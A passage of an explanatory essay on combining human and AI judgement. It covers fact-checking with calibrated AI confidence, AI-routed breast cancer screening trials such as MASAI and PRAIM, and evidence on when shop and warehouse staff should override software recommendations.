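Agarwal and colleagues' calculations suggest that exaggerating the AI's confidence for the same reason would raise accuracy only until people learned what the figures meant. They predicted 73.5% accuracy if the system reported its real probabilities. If it instead reported 100% whenever the real figure was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less, accuracy would be 74.7% as long as people responded as they had to the real figures. Once they learned what the exaggerated figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration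 would have removed information they could use. People do seem able to learn this. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found that people corrected for an AI's misleading confidence after repeated experience.

### Too much faith in their own judgement

In Krass's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring recalls that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. They might have underestimated the AI or been overconfident in their own judgement, and the probabilities they gave suggest overconfidence. 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true, and 16% of those they called certainly true were false.

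To separate the two explanations, the researchers estimated how much weight people gave to the AI and to their own evidence. In a simple version of the calculation, both weights should be about 1, but participants gave the AI 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6. The radiologists had given the AI only 0.26 and their own evidence about 0.9.

An example shows why the second weight matters more here. Suppose that half of a batch of statements are true, that a person's own search supports a 70% chance that one of them is true, and that the AI independently gives it 25%. The person's odds are 7/3 and the AI's are 1/3. Each weight is applied as a power of the odds, and multiplying the results gives the combined odds:

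| Weights | Combined probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 44% | False |
| Own evidence 1.6, AI 0.8 | 62% | True |
| Only the AI's weight corrected | 56% | True |
| Only the person's weight corrected | 49% | False |

Telling this person to trust the AI more would not change the verdict, but correcting their overconfidence in their own search would. The researchers found the same pattern in the full data with a more flexible model. Correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

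Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments also differed in task and in AI. Double counting misled the radiologists but was a smaller problem for the fact-checkers, whose judgements overlapped little with the AI's.

People also put in less effort when they could see the AI's rating, spending 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48 and using outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. Effort fell most when the AI was confident, with participants spending about 40% less time on statements it gave a probability of 100% than on those it gave 50%. This is sensible if the AI is reliable, and it did little harm. The researchers estimate that people's own evidence became noticeably worse only for statements the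 AI rated below 25%, where that evidence was 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right verdict.

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters put in nearly 40% less effort when the AI was more accurate. When effort falls that much, it could be better to hide some of the AI's information so that people keep looking for their own.

### Replacing GPT-4o with a 2026 model

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They did not recruit anyone new. Instead, they kept V from the first stage and replaced only the AI's probabilities, using 5,000 of the statements:

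| AI | AI alone | Person decides every case, with AI's probability | Best hybrid | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With Sol and web search, people would receive less than a third as many statements as with GPT-4o. The best hybrid's lead over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4, based on the researchers' unrounded figures. Most of the statements people would still receive are close to the cut-offs, where a person is hardly better than the AI. People would have to check about 35 statements for each additional correct verdict, compared with about 20 with GPT-4o.

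Having a person decide every case made the verdicts slightly more accurate than GPT-4o's own. With Sol, the newer model, it would produce 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than letting the AI decide alone.

The hybrid's remaining advantage of 0.4 points may not be real. V assumes that people do equally well on any statement with the same AI probability, whichever AI produced it. But statements that leave a model with web search uncertain are probably harder for people than those that left GPT-4o uncertain without it. If so, people would do worse on them than V predicts.

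Sol is also probably more accurate than its score in the table indicates. The researchers examined 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with the database and found the database's label wrong or ambiguous in 12. They had earlier checked 50 random statements, where they disagreed with three labels and could not settle three others. The paper calls this very few, but six in 50 is 12%, close to Sol's apparent error rate of 13.6%. Flaws in the database's labels therefore limit how well the test can measure a model this accurate.

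Sol had to state its probability in its answer, which may have worsened its results because such figures are often rounded. Asking GPT-4o in this way reduced its accuracy from 73.3% to 67.5%. On the other hand, a model with web access might have improved its results by finding the database itself, although its many disagreements with the labels make this less likely.

### Calibration without an answer key

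The researchers could calibrate the AI because they had a label for every statement. A newsroom has no labels for the claims it is checking today, and the older claims it has labels for may be of different kinds. Without labels to correct it, an overconfident model would decide statements that people should check, as in the card-payment example.

Several studies suggest that a model's stated confidence is not safe to use uncorrected. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found it systematically too high on three sets of claims. On one set, the average gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence and its accuracy was about 24 percentage points. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models four-option questions designed to expose overconfidence, such as asking for the fifth word of a particular chapter. Five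 of the models had worse Brier scores than someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence.

Results can be much better on ordinary factual claims. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested GPT-5.4 with web search on 95 claims. It got 93 right, and its confidence was within about one percentage point of its accuracy on average. Yang also built a version that could answer "uncertain". It withheld a verdict on six claims but still got two of the others wrong, as many as the version that answered everything. A person would have had six claims to check, and the AI would have made just as many mistakes, though with so few claims this could be chance.

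Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if an organisation has enough labelled cases. Confidence that does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones is a more serious problem. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), the model Kimi K2.6 answered 30.5% of specialist medical questions correctly, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance at picking out the correct answers. Calibration would not help decide which answers people should check, because it would give every answer about the same confidence, like the fraud model that gives every payment a 1% risk.

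### Professionals who know that the AI has deferred

The participants were members of the public checking politically neutral facts that they could usually look up. Professional fact-checkers also deal with disputed claims and claims that nobody has yet investigated. They might do much better than the public when the AI is unsure, in which case the best policy would automate less. But differences in skill among the participants hardly mattered, since setting separate cut-offs for the more and less accurate halves would have raised predicted accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

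It is less certain that professionals will behave as expected when they know the AI is passing them its doubtful cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 US clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and chose treatments. An AI gave a score for each condition. For some clinicians, the system hid scores that were likely to mislead and showed a message that the model "defers to you".

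The researchers chose which scores to hide using the known diagnoses, so that about 89% of the hidden scores were wrong. A real system could not select them so well. The results for those conditions were:

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The misleading scores | 50% | 41% | 55% |
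| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad advice prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones than they did without any AI. When the AI showed no advice about a condition, they may have assumed the patient did not have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they understood this did not follow. The scores shown for other conditions may also have distracted them. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed almost no additional treatments, but this comparison was exploratory, and they also differed from the other clinicians in age and training.

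When the system hid the AI's probability from the fact-checkers, it still told them that 57% of the statements passed to them were true. The message to these clinicians gave no equivalent figure, such as the share of patients who have pneumonia when the model defers on that diagnosis. Adding the base rate might stop people from reading meaning into a deferral, but neither experiment compared messages with and without it.

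## Breast screening in Sweden: an AI that decides how many radiologists read

Routing usually determines whether a person sees a case at all. A Swedish breast screening trial used an AI's risk score more cautiously, to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each woman's X-ray. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women and followed them for at least two years to see which cancers screening had missed.

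### Double reading

European screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. In most programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

The second reading finds few additional cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate of 0.44 per 1,000 women, or about 2,300 extra readings for each additional cancer found. Many countries are short of breast radiologists. Two readers also miss some cancers, which may appear as interval cancers, diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. In 20–30% of these cases, the earlier mammogram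 turns out to show highly suspicious signs, so a better system could find more cancers as well as save work.

### One reader for most women, two for the riskiest

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Half the women got standard double reading. For the other half, an AI called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that roughly a tenth would get each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

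The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read the image without the marks before turning them on. They had instructions to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A person made the final decision on every mammogram.

Lång and colleagues' interim report, on the first 80,000 women, shows how well the score sorted the mammograms:

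| AI's risk score | Radiologists reading | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the women had 85% of the detected cancers, so a second reader would probably have found few more cancers among the rest. But the table leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed. In earlier studies, the same version of the AI had given its top score to only 45% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer. The researchers therefore had to wait for the follow-up to learn whether the design was safe.

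### More cancers found with fewer readings

The results for all the women come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
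|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives and 44% fewer readings. Dropping the second reader for everyone would have saved only slightly more readings. The researchers didn't measure reading time, but at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the saving is about 970 hours.

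Most of the 76 additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such a cancer early may save a woman's life, or it may be overdiagnosis if the cancer would never have harmed her. Low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, a common concern about overdiagnosis, did not increase, but the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

Overdiagnosis would also affect the sensitivity figures. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so sensitivity was 338/420 = 80.5% with AI and 262/355 = 73.8% without. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of the 65 would presumably have been found at the next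 screening, some may be due to chance, and some might never have caused symptoms. Every cancer found at screening raises the calculated sensitivity, even one that would never have caused symptoms. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial was not set up to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### What the non-inferiority test shows

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 12% lower with AI. The researchers had designed the trial to test only whether the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers than the other group. This is a non-inferiority test, which a new method passes if even the unfavourable end of the confidence interval is within a margin chosen beforehand.

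The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The new method passed, because 1.18 is below 1.20. But the interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more (about 0.3 more per 1,000 women). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore goes too far in reporting that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening.

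Lång and colleagues chose the 20% margin by weighing interval cancers against the work saved, which is partly a value judgement. A programme that would not accept even 10% more interval cancers can't use this trial to rule out an increase of that size.

### Routing, scores and marks

MASAI tested several changes at once, so its results can't separate their effects. Compared with the control group, the radiologists had fewer second readers, and they also had risk scores, marks on the images and an instruction about the riskiest cases. Removing a reader is unlikely to find more cancers, so the extra detection probably came from the information on the screen, and the reduced workload from the routing. To check this, researchers would need to test the routing and the marks separately as well as together.

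Other studies give some support to this explanation. Hernström and colleagues describe two in which a single reader plus an AI found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest MASAI did better partly because its radiologists had the AI's information while reading, although the software also differed.

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to bias them. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a mammogram was low-risk and to miss less when they knew it was high-risk. In the chest X-ray experiment, seeing an AI's probabilities did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but those radiologists were new to the tool and had no marks showing them where to look.

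The Swedish radiologists were told to recall every woman the AI placed in the riskiest group, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39% of these 655 women. If they had recalled all of them, there would have been many more false positives. A radiologist might also trust a low score and overlook a cancer. The interval cancers give some reassurance about that, but Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow if people come to regard the AI as safe.

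### Favourable conditions

Screening suits this kind of hybrid unusually well. The task is stable, since radiologists see the same standard views each time and decide whether to recall the woman. Years of screening had established the base rate, and the researchers could use the local population's scores to set the cut-off for the riskiest 1%. Every mammogram already had two readers, so the AI could save a lot of work and still leave a person to decide each case.

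The screening programme also finds out about its mistakes, unlike a shop that blocks a legitimate card payment. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and the cancer registry records later diagnoses among women the radiologists had cleared.

Other programmes may not get the same results. The trial used one AI and one make of mammography machine, and its 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced, worked at a single unit. The second reader could see the first reader's verdict, which may have made standard double reading less effective than it is where the two work independently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI reading alone and found an average AUROC of 0.89. The expected range for a new programme was 0.73 to 0.96, so each programme needs to test an AI on its own mammograms before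 using it.

### An alert only when the AI disagrees

In PRAIM, a German study, two radiologists still read each mammogram, and AI was used to check their work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed where to look and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

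Among the 260,739 women screened with AI support, radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 cases and accepted it in 1,077. Of those women, 204 had cancer, or one for every 11 women with an alert. Unlike many sepsis alarms, these safety-net alerts never repeated what the radiologist had already concluded.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The evidence is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI. They used it more often on mammograms it had tagged as normal, so the two groups differed. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported difference depends on the adjustment.

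### Is the remaining reader needed?

In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI assessed each mammogram, and any of them could send it to a consensus meeting. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that one radiologist plus AI, and AI alone, were both non-inferior to standard double reading in the number of cancers found. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, adds that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged their mammogram than if a radiologist had.

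But "AI alone" is a little misleading, because the AI replaced only the two first readers. Two radiologists at the consensus meeting still decided whether to recall each woman it flagged. The study supports letting an AI choose which mammograms people discuss, but it doesn't show that an AI could make the recall decisions.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used a similar design for 15,356 women in Germany, with what the manufacturer says is the same algorithm as in MASAI. The readers and the AI together found 115 cancers:

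| Who reads first | Cancers found | Mammograms sent to consensus |
|---|---|---|
| One average radiologist | 88 | 887 |
| AI | 102 | 1,223 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 |
| One radiologist and AI | 111 | 1,848 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 |

The AI beat the average radiologist, but adding that radiologist still raised the number of cancers found from 102 to 111, because the two missed different cancers. Each additional cancer took about 1,700 readings, fewer than the 2,300 a second human reader usually needs. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a less aggressive type, while the 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive and harder to treat. These numbers are small, but they suggest that counting cancers without considering their type may overstate how well AI can replace radiologists.

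### Letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms

A programme could have radiologists read only the doubtful mammograms and let the AI clear the rest. In MASAI's interim results, radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 mammograms they read that the AI had scored from 1 to 7. At 50 mammograms an hour, they would spend about 100 hours reading for each cancer found.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in Germany if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists using AI had recalled 1,905 women from this group, and 20 of them had cancer. Automation would have spared the other 1,885 women an unnecessary recall, but screening would have missed the 20 cancers. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. These simulated results include the benefit of the safety net on the other mammograms.

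Radiologists also know things about some women that the image doesn't show. Among the Swedish women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of the 440 recalls happened because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump. An AI that judges only the image would clear some of these women. A simple rule could prevent this by sending every woman who reports a symptom to a radiologist, whatever her score.

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this kind of automation on 31,301 women. The AI cleared the low-risk mammograms, and two radiologists read the others with its help. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that about two-thirds of mammograms needed no radiologist. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the workload fell by more than 60% and detection rose by over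 15%, but recalls also rose by around 14%. Clearing mammograms can't cause recalls, so the extra recalls must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support. Each mammogram also had a standard double reading to protect women whose cancer the AI had missed, a protection that would be absent in a programme that relied on the AI.

Newer software may strengthen the case for automation. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a later version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with an earlier version. The share with lower scores, where a human reader might still be useful, therefore fell by about half. The later version was no better for interval cancers.

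Official guidance is more cautious. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's national guidelines now suggest using AI to assign each mammogram to one or two human readers, much as MASAI did. In Britain, a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether AI can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). Under both approaches, a person still reads every image.

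## Shops and warehouses: staff who overrule the software

The radiologists in the Swedish trial often decided against recalling women whom the AI had placed in the riskiest group. Staff in shops and warehouses also overrule software, and their overrides are easier to evaluate than a doctor's because the company can often measure the effect on packing time, stock or profit within weeks. This lets researchers collect the evidence about overrides that Paul Meehl demanded.

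### Boxes that are hard to pack

When a customer orders several items from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software chooses a box and specifies which items go in it and in what order. The software is designed to waste as little space as possible. A tight box saves cardboard, but the items may fit in only one arrangement, and a packer who can't find it loses time fetching a larger box.

Some of the software's instructions are impossible to carry out. *A Two-Stage 3D Bin Packing Algorithm* (Goslinga, 2022) describes how software at the online supermarket Picnic compared the volume of the groceries with the volume of the container but ignored their dimensions. By that method, a two-litre poster tube 60 cm long would fit in a 27-litre box measuring 30 cm on each side, although the tube is too long for the box. Picnic left a margin by filling containers to at most 85% of their volume, but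 workers were still sometimes given impossible packings.

Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied packers at Alibaba's logistics division, who departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box. The researchers identified two causes. Sometimes a worker has information that the software lacks, such as that a soft toy can be squashed, and finds a better solution. At other times the worker can't or won't follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because the order contains many items or awkward shapes.

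The researchers changed the instructions Alibaba's software gave its packers, rather than training the packers to follow them more closely or punishing them for switching boxes. They built a machine-learning model to predict which orders would lead a worker to switch to a larger box, and the new software adjusted its instructions for those orders in advance. They tested it over two weeks in 2018 on 782,360 packages handled by 757 workers, randomly assigning each order to the new software or the original.

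*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of the targeted packages with the new software, compared with 29.5% with the original. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

The model's predictions were useful but rough. The 29.5% is about five times the rate at which workers departed from instructions overall, so the model did pick out difficult orders. However, workers using the original software did not need a larger box for the other 70% of targeted packages, so assigning one to every targeted package would waste cardboard in most cases. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the time saved is worth more than any extra spending on boxes, and that the new software could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year. The new software still removed only about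 a fifth of the switches on the packages it targeted.

The packers could still override the software. The model predicted only switches to larger boxes, so this freedom let workers use a better way to pack an order when they saw one.

### When overriding pays

A packer finds out within a minute or so whether a box is too small, but a merchant who overrules software about car parts may wait months to find out who was right, and may never learn what the software's choice would have earned. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured the effect of such overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts, which let its merchants override a data-driven tool in case they had information the tool lacked. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

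That figure supports full automation, but it is an average of good and bad overrides. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports that the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining products.

A likely reason is that past sales don't predict demand well for a product whose sales are growing. Brake pads for a common ten-year-old car have a long sales record, so a model can estimate demand for them well. A part for a newer car may have sold slowly so far because most of those cars are still under warranty and their owners go to the dealer. A merchant who knows that the warranties are about to expire can expect a rise in demand that past sales don't show.

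The retailer could therefore automate decisions on mature and declining parts and let merchants override the software on growing ones. This simple rule would route decisions without a confidence score from the model. The retailer would still need to test it, since merchants might behave differently if they could override only some of the recommendations.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found a similar pattern in forecasting at a large retailer. Managers improved on the model's forecasts by overriding it selectively when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain. They made the forecasts worse when they were under pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives. A manager who wants a bigger budget, for instance, has a reason to forecast high sales even without new information.

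Staff can also override the software out of habit. In a field experiment on automatic restocking, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers constantly delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. The paper attributes this to behavioural biases. Local knowledge would explain an early order before a busy weekend, but it is less likely to explain constantly doing the opposite of what the system recommends.

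A company can also try to predict which overrides will be bad. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this in an experiment covering 32,000 products in 12 countries, in which staff proposed changes to prices that an algorithm had set. The researchers used a predictive measure to pick out the proposals likely to do worst, then blocked them for some products and allowed them for others. The company did significantly better on average where the proposals were blocked. The experiment shows that a model can usefully screen people's proposals, although people usually check the model instead. It doesn't show that staff were bad at pricing in general, because it deliberately tested their least promising ideas.

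A newer public-sector experiment supports leaving some decisions to people. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts were randomly given lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. Algorithmic assignment reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The managers used their discretion to match cases to analysts, and presumably knew things about their staff that the algorithm didn't take into account.

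The Peruvian researchers also added suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 points. If the two effects are independent, the agency would do best to let managers assign the cases and have software add the dates.

### Correcting a formula that looks simple

Explaining to staff how software works can lead them to overrule it more often. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) found this in an experiment at Tapestry, the company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. They studied the employees, called allocators, who decide how many of each product to send to each store, and published the results in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*.

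For half of the decisions, the allocators got recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, plus data such as promotions and holidays. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that the allocators accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations, although they couldn't see how it produced them. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

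The researchers also interviewed 14 employees, ten of whom made such decisions. When the simple formula gave allocators a surprising recommendation, they tried to work out what had gone wrong. They often made up a story linking the sales figures to the result and used it to justify changing the number. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject a recommendation because they think they understand a complicated process better than they do.

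Suppose a store sold 6, 6 and 18 handbags in the last three weeks, and the formula gives these weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. It recommends sending

0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 18 = 12 bags.

An allocator who can see that the 18 accounts for most of the recommended 12 decides that a few tourists caused it and sends 6. The explanation may be right, but if the allocator has no evidence of tourists and demand has risen, the store runs out. The machine-learning model might also have recommended 12, but the allocator would have had no single number to explain away.

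The two algorithms differed in another way that affected trust. The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and the interviews suggest that this reassured them. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the model being opaque. To find out, Tapestry would have to involve allocators in testing the simple formula too, or offer an opaque model that none of their colleagues had tested.

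Greater acceptance is also useful only if the recommendations are good. Staff who follow a model because they can't dispute its recommendations will presumably follow it when it is wrong too, for example when a store is about to close for repairs and the model has no data on the closure.

### A festival missing from the data

The allocators needed a way to tell a good reason for an override from a plausible story. Maya Balakrishnan, Kris Ferreira and Jordan Tong looked at this problem in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They argue that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, and to use the same weights every time. If H is the person's forecast and A is the algorithm's, the final forecast is

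F = wH + (1 − w)A,

where w stays the same whether or not the person knows something the algorithm lacks. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting.

Imagine a baker whose software forecasts sales of 100 loaves in an ordinary week, which is correct. The baker tends to be too optimistic and would have guessed 120. One week there is a local festival, which will bring in customers for another 80 loaves. The software has no data on festivals and still forecasts 100, while the baker adds 80 to the usual guess and gets 200. If one week in ten has a festival, the possible ways of combining the forecasts compare as follows:

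| Method | Forecast in an ordinary week | Forecast in a festival week | Average error per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 100 | 180 | – |
| Software alone | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| Baker alone | 120 | 200 | 20 |
| Half software, half baker | 110 | 150 | 12 |
| Software, plus 80 for a festival | 100 | 180 | 0 |

Averaging goes wrong in both kinds of week. In an ordinary week, the baker has no extra information, so including the baker's forecast moves the average away from the right answer. In the festival week, the baker has valuable information, but the average uses only part of it and the shop runs out of bread. With these numbers, giving the baker's forecast any fixed weight above zero produces a larger average error than ignoring it.

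The festival is like the professor's broken leg. The baker should start from the software's forecast and change it only for the festival.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested their account in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants did tend to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable, and not closely enough when it wasn't.

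In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced prediction error by 25%. A baker who knows that the algorithm uses past sales and the weather but not local events can tell that a festival calls for an adjustment. Knowing which facts it uses also prevents people from adjusting for something the software has already counted. If the software had already raised its forecast to 180 because of the festival, a baker who added another 80 would bake far too much, much like the radiologists who counted the same shadow twice.

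A third experiment discouraged averaging directly and encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. Error fell by 34%.

These results don't really conflict with those from Tapestry, because the two studies gave people different kinds of explanation. The allocators could follow the formula's arithmetic, so they had something to dispute in every recommendation. The participants in the online experiment learned only what the algorithm had taken into account, which helped them see what it had left out.

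Companies can apply the same idea by changing what they ask their staff. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that this gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors. The baker would answer zero in an ordinary week and 80 in the festival week, and the habit of guessing 20 loaves too many would never affect the forecast.

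The method still depends on people recognising what counts as information. The baker in the example knows exactly how many extra loaves will sell because of the festival, but a real baker might expect to sell 80 extra and sell only 30 of them. If the shop records the size of each adjustment and the reason for it, it can later check which reasons were worth acting on.

### Instructions that people can't carry out

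The baker can follow the software's forecast by baking that number of loaves, but other advice is harder to use. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri studied a computer game in which players manage a kitchen and assign chopping, cooking and plating to virtual workers. After a few rounds the chef leaves, and the player has to fill the same orders with only a sous-chef and a server.

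An algorithm had analysed earlier games and produced the tip that the server should cook twice. The sous-chef needs 8 ticks of the game's clock to cook a burger, so cooking all four would take 32. The best possible time for the whole order is 34 ticks, which would leave only two to chop the first burger and plate the last. The tip sounds wrong because the server is slower at cooking and needs 12 ticks per burger.

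In an earlier experiment with 1,011 players, Bastani and colleagues found that 19% of those who got this tip reached the best possible time in the final round, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. Yet only 24–48% of players followed it, depending on the round. Between 83% and 88% followed a more intuitive tip from previous players, that the server should cook once.

Lee and Sinchaisri read what the 247 players given the algorithm's tip wrote about it. Many distrusted it, but others were willing to follow it and couldn't make it work. The tip covered how often the server should cook, but players still had to plan everything else around it. One player ignored the tip for two rounds and took 38 ticks each time, then followed it and twice finished in 34. Another followed it at once, took 41 ticks, gave up on it, and took 38 in every later round. A third had the server cook twice in three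 rounds and never finished in under 40.

For people in this position, following good advice makes the result worse, at least at first. One player who disliked the tip complained that "i didn't receive any bonuses in those weeks". Others wrote that they got lost partway through or couldn't keep track of whether the server had cooked. Some wondered whether they were at fault, including the player who never got below 40. In a follow-up study, Lee and Sinchaisri found that players were less inclined to use a tip if it seemed counterintuitive, was hard to carry out or had led to bad results.

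A warehouse worker can face the same difficulty with more at stake. Suppose a packer has a target of 60 packages an hour, or one a minute. If six of the boxes the software prescribes are too small and each switch takes 30 seconds, the 60 packages take 63 minutes. Unlike nurses, who can ignore constant false alarms, the packer has to deal with each error because the box won't close. The packer therefore misses the target and disobeys six instructions. A manager who looks only at the totals will conclude that the packer is slow and careless, when the software made the target unreachable.

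Experienced staff may also resist advice because they will have to answer for the consequences. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, had corporate IT support workers resolve problems both by their usual method and with a tool that listed the most likely solutions. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. The least and most experienced workers both tended to ignore correct advice, apparently for different reasons. Novices had trouble judging whether a suggestion was right. Veterans were best able to spot the tool's mistakes, but in interviews they said that it lacked their knowledge of the company's systems and that they felt accountable for any unintended effects of its suggestions.

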